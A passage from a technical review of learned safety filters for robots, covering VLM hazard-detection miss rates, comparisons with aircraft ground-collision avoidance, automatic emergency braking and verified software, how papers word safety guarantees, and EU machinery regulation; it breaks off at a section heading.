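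Even the weaker performance was useful in operation. When Safe-Guard could reject the policy's plans and make the robot retreat, the share of simulated trials with a hazard fell from 27.0% to 10.8% on familiar tasks and from 29.8% to 17.3% on unfamiliar ones. Over 400 trials, a conventional collision check with exact positions from the simulator cut the number with a bad contact from 52 to 11, but the number with a dropped object only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard cut the drops to 25. A filter that computes distances to obstacles does not account for a slipping grip, so a learned judgement can add protection that a correct map of obstacles would not.

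*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of open models on 34,912 labelled frames from recordings of robots moving among people and obstacles. It tests how well they distinguish safe, potentially unsafe and unsafe moments, and whether they give warnings early enough to act on. Qwen classified the frames best and had the most trustworthy confidence scores, but InternVL gave stronger early warnings in several configurations. The model that recognises danger best may therefore not be the one that leaves the robot time to brake.

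### Actions that are wrong because of what they mean

Some actions are dangerous only because of the objects involved. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs scenes that require the same motion, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, acted as a judge between the policy and the robot. It received the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction, and answered "allow" or "refuse". On "refuse", the software held the arm still. This safety check has no barrier function, but a filter with a learned safe set would depend on the same kind of judgement.

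The judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, 93% of hazards to people, 75% of food hazards and 73% of chemical hazards, but none of the hazards to property. When the robot was about to throw away valuables, the judge put the risk at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and allowed it. Only five of the benchmark's 51 scenarios involve property, so the zero comes from a narrow range of cases. But repeating the question would not help, because Chen and colleagues had set the model to give its most likely answer every time. This gap is not visible in the 77% average across categories. False alarm rates also varied, with 33% for fire and zero for privacy.

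Much of the judge's ability came from the wording of the instruction. It caught 91.6% of the hazards with the instruction alone, 24.2% with the image alone, and 83.3% with both. The image-only test is partly unfair, since a photograph doesn't show what the robot is about to do. But the instructions in this benchmark name the dangerous object, as in "Place the phone onto the cooktop". A person who asks a robot for a glass of water will not mention the laptop on the way. The judge would then have to find the hazard in the image, where it was weakest, so 83.3% may overstate what it would catch.

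The HazardArena experiments also complicate the argument that filters matter less as policies improve, because a more skilful policy does more harm when the requested task is itself harmful. Chen and colleagues trained four policies on safe tasks only, and as the policies got better at those tasks, they also completed more of the matching dangerous ones. On a real arm, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It succeeded in 82% of its attempts to hand a hazardous object to a doll that stood in for a baby. For these hazards, u rises with ability, and so does the value of a check that accounts for what the objects are.

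Models can also err in opposite directions in different settings. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), on hazards at construction sites, cites a benchmark on which general VLMs flagged more rule violations than experts did. They caught most real violations but raised many false alarms, whereas most models in the tabletop test missed failures and passed harmless frames. An engineer who corrected for the bias in one setting could worsen the opposite bias in the other.

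### Features that do not separate danger from safety

A latent safety filter works on the features that a network extracts from an image, rather than on words. Its weakness is that a safe image and an unsafe one may have similar features. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user specify a hazard with a picture of the outcome to avoid. The filter then treats a state as a failure if its features are similar enough to the picture's. They tested the method on a simulated car, for which they could calculate exactly which states make entering the forbidden zone unavoidable.

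With the raw features of a world model, the filter judged 48.0% of those doomed states safe. The share fell to 8.2% after Agrawal and colleagues trained an extra layer to make similarity follow the real distance between the car's positions. They list these figures as false-positive rates, but their precision and recall imply that "positive" means safe, so these are the dangerous errors. Overall accuracy again obscures the problem, because most states were safe. The same numbers imply that the filter with raw features classified about 89% of all states correctly.

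The extra layer needed training examples with known distances, so someone had to define similarity to a failure in advance. Agrawal and colleagues also say that the method adapts only to images like those the world model saw in training. When a real arm swept small objects across a table, raw DINOv2 features gave ineffective estimates of safety. Other researchers' filters worked well with DINOv2 when they trained a failure classifier on top of it, so the features may contain the necessary information even if a simple similarity score does not extract it.

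Sometimes the learned features that a filter relies on omit a hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a ball in a maze with a block that only the camera images show. One encoder received those images, but its features did not retain the block. In two of the three designs tested, almost every safe move fell into the same small region of feature space as a hazardous one, so a filter could not tell them apart. In the third design, whose features retained the block, fewer than half of the safe moves had this problem, and the calibrated filter refused about half as many safe actions. An engineer looking at the camera feed would see the block and have no reason to suspect that the filter had lost it.

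### Hazards that a camera cannot see

Better features cannot help if the sensor never records the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. A filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed to do so in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary colour camera, but it lifted the pan every time with an infrared camera added.

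A simple classifier using the colour camera's features identified overheating with 87.0% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy was 62.6%, not far above guessing. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a test that estimates how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes. The colour image removed about 22% of that uncertainty, and the infrared image removed 80%.

They partly remedied this by training a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. With the colour camera alone, the filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than the filter with infrared input and at more variable temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk, but not how to estimate the wax's temperature.

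The second experiment involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens but cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with only the camera estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused one. With a touch sensor on the finger, this happened once. Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that it would allow about 12% of spills. With either filter, rice spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter blocked 82% of harmless pours, while the filter with touch blocked 40%. Calibration reduced the camera-only filter's missed spills but made it block more harmless pours, because the camera still could not show whether the bottle was full.

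Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address hazards that are missing from the training data. They point out that ordinary latent filters can confidently classify an unfamiliar, risky situation as safe. Their filter also estimates how uncertain the world model is because of missing data. It steers the robot away from known failures and from states where this uncertainty exceeds a limit set by conformal prediction. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter predicted unsafe situations and proposed safe actions similar to those in its training data.

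Unlike AEGIS, this gives a robot a signal during operation that the learned part may be wrong. But the signal measures unfamiliarity, not danger. A pan of wax overheating on a hotplate may look like the pans in the training data, so the uncertainty could stay low. A harmless new tablecloth could stop the robot.

### From a test score to the miss rate

None of these miss rates is the value of m for a robot at work. In the test of eleven VLMs, half the frames showed failures, and the frames came from a set of recordings in which 88.6% of the runs contained a violation. Including so many failures makes it possible to measure misses, but it also makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. If one frame in a hundred showed a failure, Gemini at its measured rates would raise about 56 correct alarms and 475 false ones in 10,000 frames, so only about one alarm in ten would be real.

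The difference between test cases and the policy's own mistakes also matters. Although π0.5 itself caused the failures in those 250 frames, they show contacts that had already happened, and a filter has to act earlier. Shan and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point because they measured the same detector both ways. Safe-Guard missed 7.5% of the hazards in a set of new examples made by deliberately disturbing good demonstrations. When they replayed plans that the policy itself had proposed during operation, it missed 18.0% of the hazardous ones. Part of the gap may come from a stricter standard for raising an alarm, since the false-alarm rate was also lower on the replayed plans, at 5.3% against 8.1%. Even so, an engineer who had taken m from the test set would have underestimated it by more than half.

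A score also applies only to one model with one prompt at one kind of site. The tabletop test covered GPT-5.5, and its scores do not carry over to GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol, which Shan and colleagues were testing within about three months. Safe-Guard scored 16 points lower on unfamiliar tasks, which shows that a change of site can lower a score even when the model stays the same.

Supporters of filters can reasonably reply that the test is easy to rerun. In the earlier example, a whole robot needed about 3,000 encounters to produce 150 dangerous moments. The judge in HazardArena takes about three seconds per image, so engineers can test it on 150 images in less than eight minutes. Testing it on 3,000 images takes two and a half hours, and finding no misses would put the miss rate on images of that kind below 0.1%. A team can repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and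 can add frames from its own site, including every near miss its robots record.

Small tests are much better at ruling a model out than at approving one. The first few images will expose a model that misses 44% of failures, and the results in the table above are reason enough not to let any of those eleven models define a safe set alone. Approving a model requires images that represent the site and labels more accurate than the model. Two people who checked the 300 questions in *WAtcher* agreed with 97.3% of the labels, which is very good for such work but not accurate enough to confirm a miss rate of 0.1%.

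The labels also mark only the hazards that somebody recognised. Kim and colleagues knew when the wax was too hot because they had mounted an infrared camera to label the data. If they had labelled the data from the colour images, they would have marked many overheated pans as safe, and a filter that left those pans on the hotplate would have passed the test.

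## The record of protective systems and verified software in use

For the filters described so far that take their constraints from a vision-language model (VLM) or a language model, developers report benchmark scores, simulations and short trials on real robots, but no accident counts from months of work in a home, warehouse or hospital. This research therefore provides no direct evidence on whether such a filter reduces harm outside the laboratory.

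The closest comparisons come from two other areas. Pilots and drivers have used protective systems that act on imperfect information about hazards, and crash counts are public. Programmers have used software with machine-checked proofs, and researchers have searched that software for remaining faults.

### The F-16 and its terrain map

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a recorded voice called "pull up" and the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

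Auto GCAS is a safety filter whose nominal policy is a human pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map, and switches to one fixed recovery manoeuvre only when a crash is imminent. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it, which limits the harm from a needless recovery. Intervening so late probably also keeps needless recoveries rare, since few alert pilots would still be diving at that point.

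The US Air Force tested its automatic ground collision avoidance system before putting it into service. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, if the recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies. By May 2016, the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved four pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, now credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

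The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flights into terrain and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The count of saves cannot confirm this estimate of its capability, because calculating a miss rate also requires the number of dives that the system failed to stop.

For Auto GCAS, the perception assumption is that the map and the aircraft's estimated position correctly locate the ground. Engineers can check both in advance. Terrain doesn't move, so one survey serves thousands of flights, and some extra height covers small errors, as in the theorems for bounded errors. That extra height may not cover a hazard missing from the map, such as a new mast, and a terrain map doesn't show other aircraft. The recovery also depends on the jet responding as predicted, and Hobbs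 and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

Another advantage of the map over a learned safe set is that it shares almost nothing with the pilot. It stays just as accurate when the pilot faints or loses track of which way is up, so the system's misses should be nearly independent of the pilot's mistakes. A robot's filter, by contrast, often uses the same camera as the policy it corrects.

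A filter with a barrier function has also flown on a modified F-16 test jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 scenarios flown over five flights. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the jet approaches a limit. It kept the jet within limits on g-force, altitude and position in every scenario, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, but the result does show that such a filter can work on a fast, complicated machine. It is not evidence about learned safe sets, because people chose the limits, such as the altitude floor.

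### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent crash with something ahead and the driver hasn't reacted. It has to detect obstacles as they appear, so it is more like a robot's filter than Auto GCAS is. It depends on the sensors finding the obstacle and measuring the gap correctly, and on the car slowing as quickly as predicted.

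The best evidence on AEB comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police reports of crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023. The partnership did not know how far each car had travelled, so it used crashes in which the car was hit from behind as a measure of exposure. Being hit from behind should depend on how much a car is on the road and not on its own AEB. The estimate is

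reduction = 1 − (E_striking / E_struck) / (N_striking / N_struck)

where E counts crashes of cars with the system, N counts crashes of cars without it, and the subscripts show whether the car ran into the vehicle ahead or was hit from behind. If cars without AEB hit others 100 times for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with AEB do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. PARTS also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the model year.

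*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), an earlier study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares nearly 1,500 crashes of the same models with and without pedestrian AEB. The first four rows of the table below are PARTS estimates and the last three are from IIHS.

| Type of crash | Reduction with the system |
|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all severities | 49.1% |
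| Running into the vehicle ahead, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% |
| Running into the vehicle ahead, fatal or serious injury | 41.8% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% |
| Hitting a pedestrian in daylight | 32% |
| Hitting a pedestrian on a lit road at dawn, dusk or night | 33% |
| Hitting a pedestrian on an unlit road at night | None |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced crashes with the vehicle ahead by 48.5% to 49.7% (95% confidence interval). PARTS compared cars in everyday use, so this estimate includes the effect of any drivers paying less attention because they trust the system. The reduction rose from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. PARTS could not tell whether AEB was switched on at the time of a crash, so its effect when on may be larger.

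The method could also hide harm that AEB causes. If AEB brakes for no reason, the car behind may run into it, and the formula treats that crash as exposure. If needless braking made cars with AEB 10% more likely to be hit from behind, a true reduction of 44% would appear as 49%. A second estimate suggests that any such bias is small. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* cites a PARTS study that found a 50% reduction using the cars' actual mileage, compared with 48% using the crash-based method. Even so, after years of mass use, the harm AEB causes is still harder to measure than the harm it prevents. When the regulator proposed in November 2026 to delay its AEB standard by two years, it asked the public for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

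### Where the braking fails

AEB is less effective on ice and snow. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) lists, for each road surface, the share of cars with AEB among those that hit the vehicle ahead and among those that were hit from behind. Putting these shares into the formula above gives a reduction of about 58% on dry roads, 25% on snow or slush and 22% on ice or frost. These figures are crude because they ignore the driver's age and the car's model year, and PARTS stresses that it did not measure effectiveness directly in this study. PARTS suggests poor traction and sensor limits as possible causes. Poor traction would violate the assumption about the car's motion and blinded sensors would violate the perception assumption, but crash reports cannot distinguish between the two.

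Darkness is a clearer case of a failure in perception. IIHS found no benefit from pedestrian AEB on unlit roads at night, although about three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Darkness makes pedestrians hard to see for both the driver and the camera. This correlation, which appears here in real crashes, makes a filter's average miss rate misleading. Distraction doesn't impair the car's sensors, and PARTS found much larger reductions in crashes with the vehicle ahead, which distraction often causes.

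Track tests show how much these failures can depend on specific conditions. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark, varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothing. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. When the dummy wore reflective strips placed to highlight body movement, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all. An engineer might intuitively expect the opposite, because road workers wear such strips to help human drivers see them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle for the ways pedestrians appear at night.

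Adding a second type of sensor did not reliably improve performance in the dark. IIHS tested eight small SUVs in full darkness. The only one that used radar alone did as well in the dark as by day, but its daytime performance was the worst of the eight. The two best performers at night combined a camera with radar, but three other cars with the same combination did no better than the two that had only cameras. Radar does not need light, so the difference among the cars with both sensors presumably lies in how their software uses the two signals. A robot with lidar and a camera would face the same problem if its software required both sensors to detect something before treating it as an obstacle.

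The systems have improved since then. In AAA's night-time tests, the share of runs in which the car avoided the pedestrian rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025 (Carey, *AAA*). High-visibility clothing still had unpredictable effects, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to the AASHTO Journal. In preliminary results for 2025 models, reported in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

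Protective systems are also weak in scenes that differ from the standard tests. AAA tested four 2026 models, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026). All four avoided crashes in the standard intersection scenarios, but three failed when another vehicle turned into their path. Safe-Guard, the hazard detector for robots, had the same weakness.

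### What cars and jets can tell us about robots

These systems suggest that a filter can prevent much harm even with an incomplete picture of the hazards. Automatic emergency braking misses many pedestrians at night, but it still roughly halves crashes with the vehicle ahead. The evidence for this comes from crash counts rather than a proof, and proving that the brakes obey the software would not have changed the result on unlit roads.

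The analogy is limited because engineers decided in advance what counts as a hazard. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, and AEB prevents collisions with vehicles and people in the car's path. Either system may fail to detect a hazard of the expected kind, but neither has to identify what kinds of hazard exist. A VLM that supplies a safe set for a kitchen has to do this, so AEB's record can't be used to estimate how often such a model would overlook the rule against carrying water above a laptop.

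A person also remains in charge in both cases. If AEB misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, whereas a robot working alone has nobody to catch what its filter misses. However, a filter has more harm to prevent on a robot, because human drivers are more careful than today's VLA policies.

A comparable record will also be hard to build for robots, because their models change quickly and no maker of household robots has data on the scale of the PARTS study. The cars in that study left the factory by July 2023, and the results came out in November 2025. Over the same period, developers replaced their leading VLMs several times. AEB also changes from one model year to the next, but PARTS could pool several years because the systems do the same job and the number of crashes is huge. Even so, the estimate for fatal and serious crashes, the outcome that matters most, rests on 1,064 cars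 with AEB and has a confidence interval of 36% to 47%.

### A compiler with a proof

Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Some data now exist, beginning with a study that same year of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. The C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code specifies.

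Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and compared the results, so that any disagreement exposed a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. That included CompCert, where the wrong code came from two places:

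- Six bugs were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. In one, the compiler treated a comparison of −1 with 0 or 1 as a comparison of unsigned numbers. On a 32-bit machine, −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295, and the comparison gives the wrong answer.
- Two bugs came from the formal description of the processor. An instruction for reserving memory has only 16 bits for the amount, but the description did not include this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that was correct for the described processor and impossible on the real one. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

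Both groups of bugs are consistent with the theorem. It did not cover the front end, and the missing limit was a false assumption about the machine, like a wrong equation of motion in a robot's filter. The assembler was unverified, but it caught the mistake because its developers had worked from the real processor rather than CompCert's description of it.

The proof was still very valuable. Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's optimisation stages, but found them in all the other compilers. After the developers fixed the reported bugs, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no more wrong code. CompCert's main developer also extended the proof in response, to cover some of the conversions that had gone wrong.

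This is the strongest evidence for the supporters' claim that proof has practical benefits, because a whole class of errors seems to have disappeared where the theorem applied. But optimisation is a large and intricate part of a compiler, so the proof covered much of what tends to go wrong. The quadratic program in a robot's filter is short and rarely causes trouble, so proving it correct removes fewer errors.

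### Three verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent when messages arrive late or machines crash. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to clients.

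Fonseca and colleagues traced 11 of the bugs to the shim layer, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system, for example to send messages or write to disk. Three more were in the specifications, so the developers had proved the wrong statement. The last two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols themselves.

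The ordinary code that turns a VLM's answer into a barrier function plays much the same role as the shim layer. In AEGIS, this code can leave out the tips of a long object, so the arm can hit a tip even if the VLM names the right object and the optimiser enforces its constraint perfectly.

Catching this kind of error doesn't require a better model. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers of robot filters could similarly feed known shapes through the geometry code and check that each fitted shape encloses its object. They could even prove that the fitted shape encloses a given set of points. Neither method would help when a depth camera returns no points for a glass vase.

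The specification bugs are more like a missing rule, but they are easier to deal with. Reviewers can take their time reading a specification because its text is fixed, and a correction applies from then on. A VLM, however, writes new constraints for every scene, and nobody reviews them before the arm moves.

### Wi-Fi and the key that devices installed twice

Most Wi-Fi networks in 2017 used a security standard called WPA2. When a device joins, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Other cryptographers had proved the encryption method secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key.

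Twelve years later, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to break the protection without learning the key. Because radio messages often get lost, the access point resends the third message if it receives no reply. Each time the device receives that message, it installs the key and resets its packet counter. An attacker who blocks the reply and lets the repeated message through can therefore make the device restart its counter with a key already in use.

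The repeated numbers matter because of how the encryption works. The device turns the key and the packet number into a string of random-looking bits S and combines it with the message P, bit by bit, using the exclusive-or operation ⊕. The encrypted packet is C = P ⊕ S. If two packets use the same key and number, S is the same for both and cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who knows or can guess the content of one packet can then read the other. Some Android and Linux devices were even more vulnerable because they reinstalled an all-zero key.

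Both theorems remained true. The key stayed secret, and the encryption method is secure if packet numbers don't repeat. But neither proof covered the step that failed. The handshake proof did not model when a device installs the key, and the encryption proof assumed that packet numbers would not repeat. A device that followed the published standard correctly was vulnerable. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with a software update that stops a device from reinstalling a key it already uses.

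A robot filter can likewise fail even when each part meets its own specification. The start-only filter in the tests by Park and colleagues had an accurate outline and a working constraint, but nothing in the design ensured that the outline was still valid after the obstacle moved. Checking only the detector's accuracy and the filter's proof would not have revealed this problem.

### Bugs and perception errors

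The faults in the three software cases persist until somebody repairs them. A compiler that mistranslates a certain comparison does so every time, so developers can find the cause from one report and fix it for every user. CompCert's developers could extend the proof, and Wi-Fi manufacturers could add the missing rule. Perception errors cannot be repaired this way. If a model misses a laptop in evening light, no line of code is at fault, and retraining the model on that scene may change its output on others.

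The assumptions also fail at different rates. Testers needed years and clever tools to find a few dozen faults around verified software, because its assumptions were nearly always true. The eleven VLMs that Tabbara and colleagues tested missed between 14% and 100% of visible failures. CompCert's record is therefore not good evidence that a filter with a proof will rarely fail, though the Wi-Fi attack doesn't show that such a proof is worthless. CompCert's unproved parts were small enough for its developers to examine one by one, whereas the unproved part of a filter that gets its constraints from a VLM is a network with billions of parameters.

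## How guarantees are worded and what certifiers accept

The perception assumption fails much more often than the assumptions behind CompCert, so it matters whether researchers state it when they announce a guarantee, and whether anyone outside the laboratory checks it before the robot goes on sale. Sceptics suspect that neither happens, and that the proof is used to call the robot safe without justification.

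### How often papers state the perception assumption

The broadest data come from the survey in which Li and colleagues proposed their schema for conditional guarantees. It covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which monitors and corrects systems while they operate. Li and colleagues extracted each paper's guarantees and the assumptions behind them, searching for terms such as "assume", "provided that" and "subject to". They left out assumptions too vague to be false, such as that the environment behaves reasonably.

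This produced 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. Li and colleagues gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags and grouped the tags into four categories. The table breaks down the 637 tags they assigned.

| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the mathematics simplifies the system, and how well the model fits | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Other agents, faults, and fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
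| Physical | Motion, actuators, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | Sensor errors and the reliability of detection | 8.5% |

The last category has about 54 tags, so at most 13% of the assumptions concerned sensing or perception, even if each tag belonged to a different assumption. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, and missed obstacles are an obvious way for a safety guarantee to fail. Yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions under safety guarantees than under guarantees of performance or feasibility (that a valid solution exists). Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses implicitly assume accurate sensing.

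The survey supports the sceptics, but less strongly than its percentages suggest. The largest tag, "system abstraction", accounts for 35.5% of the total, and Li and colleagues warn that it may include assumptions that belonged under perception. Their search terms also favoured papers on modelling and verification. A proof about a machine with exact sensors needs no perception assumption, so a low share for perception does not always mean that something was omitted, and some papers may have left the assumption out for lack of space. The survey counts how often papers state an assumption, not how often it is false. It ends in 2024, so it provides little evidence about filters that take their safe set from a VLM, most of which are newer.

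### Four descriptions of similar filters

For those newer filters, the wording of individual papers is more informative. In their introduction, Hu and colleagues credit AEGIS with "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees". The theorem behind this phrase assumes that the VLM has found the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids enclose both the obstacle and the hand, but the introduction mentions neither condition. Later in the paper, Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions that still occurred to the perception pipeline "rather than the control logic".

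They also criticise methods that train a policy to be safe, because the robot's behaviour then depends on "probabilistic model outputs rather than grounded physical constraints". But AEGIS depends on such outputs too, because a VLM and an object detector determine where the exact constraint applies.

Brunke and colleagues describe their filter as the first, to their knowledge, to integrate semantics and robot control "with formal safety guarantees". Elsewhere they define the aim more narrowly, as safe operation with respect to a set of semantic and geometric constraints. A control engineer will understand that this does not promise a complete set of constraints, but a buyer probably won't. The set can be wrong even before the language model receives a query, because the software names each object with the closest match from a fixed list of categories. An object that is not on the list gets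 the name of something else. The paper reports the language model's error rate, which a reader needs to interpret the word "guarantee", but in a different place from the guarantee claim.

Park and colleagues are more modest about KNOWS. They call its barrier function a practical safety margin rather than a certificate, and they write that their obstacle geometry "is only as good as the perception module that produces it". On one point they are even too modest. Their barrier function is

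h(n) = n·(c_R − c_O) − √(nᵀQ_R n) − √(nᵀQ_O n)

where c_R and c_O are the centres of the ellipsoids around the hand and the obstacle, Q_R and Q_O describe their shapes, and n is a direction of length 1. The formula takes the hand's nearest point along n and subtracts the obstacle's farthest point. If these lie at 12 cm and 9 cm, h is 3 cm, and any plane between them separates the two ellipsoids. Park and colleagues call h ≥ 0 a relaxation of the full condition because they dropped the variable for the plane's position. But whenever h is positive such a position exists, so a positive h does prove that the ellipsoids are apart.

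KNOWS does not enforce the barrier condition exactly. At each step the filter replaces h with a straight-line approximation, so the true h can fall faster than the condition allows. AEGIS has a similar gap, because its theorem requires the condition to hold at every instant but its software corrects commands 20 times a second, so the two designs differ less than their descriptions suggest.

Tabbara and colleagues reserve the word "guarantee" for classical filters. For their own latent safety filter, they claim "evidence" of fewer violations and partial transfer to constraints not seen in training. The filter intervenes when a learned score falls below a small positive margin, which they add to allow for learning errors but do not present as a proven bound on them.

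The criticism that the label is unearned is therefore fair for AEGIS's introduction and, to a lesser degree, for the claim by Brunke and colleagues, but not for the other two papers. All four groups disclose important limits somewhere, so the problem is mainly that the strongest words appear where most people look first. The comparison does not show that the label changes anyone's behaviour, such as an operator's decision to remove a fence.

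### European rules for safety components that learn

Most industrial robots sold in the European Union will come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive, and there will be no period in which both apply, according to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by the certification company TÜV NORD. Manufacturers must sign a declaration that they have demonstrated compliance with the essential safety requirements. Unlike a claim in a paper's introduction, this declaration makes the manufacturer responsible for compliance.

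The Regulation excludes machines specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so prototype filters often need no certificate. It also excludes household appliances that fall under certain other EU product laws, which might exempt some home robots.

For machines within the Regulation's scope, much depends on whether the filter counts as a safety component. A safety component, which can be software alone, is one that fulfils a safety function, that the manufacturer sells separately, and whose failure endangers people. The robot must also be able to work without it, as it can without a filter. The Regulation's safety requirements define risk in terms of injury or damage to health. A filter that keeps a knife away from a person's hand clearly reduces that risk, but one that keeps water away from a laptop mainly protects property, so it may not count as a safety component.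 Certifiers would then give little attention to many of the rules that a language model writes for a kitchen.

For safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", the Regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine a sample, check the manufacturer's quality system or verify each unit. Manufacturers of ordinary machinery can often assess their own products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists these components among only six categories for which third-party assessment is compulsory. The rule also applies when the filter is built into the robot, though only to the learned part. Uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology is one ground for placing a category on this list.

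It is less clear whether a VLM whose weights no longer change is "self-evolving". The Regulation's definitions do not include the term. Cristal Standards (2025), a blog on technical standards, argues that trained models count even after learning has stopped, because their complex behaviour evolved during training. This is one commentator's reading, and a manufacturer could argue that a frozen model does not evolve. A learned filter that falls outside the category might avoid compulsory third-party assessment.

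In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups asked for a delay partly because such disagreements might arise over how to interpret the new requirements. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the request covered the rules for self-evolving control systems, and that many harmonised standards would probably not appear until 2026. These European standards spell out how to meet the law, and manufacturers who follow them are presumed to comply. Without them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, take account of the state of science and technology. On that reading, a company that uses a VLM to find hazards could not ignore published tests of how often such models miss them without risking liability.

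The rules changed again in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). AI in machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, covering matters such as accuracy, human oversight and the monitoring of products after sale, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, notes that manufacturers should in principle need one assessment instead of two, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Monitoring after sale could eventually produce a record of harm in ordinary use, which exists for automatic emergency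 braking but not for robot filters.

### Whether a filter with a learned safe set could pass

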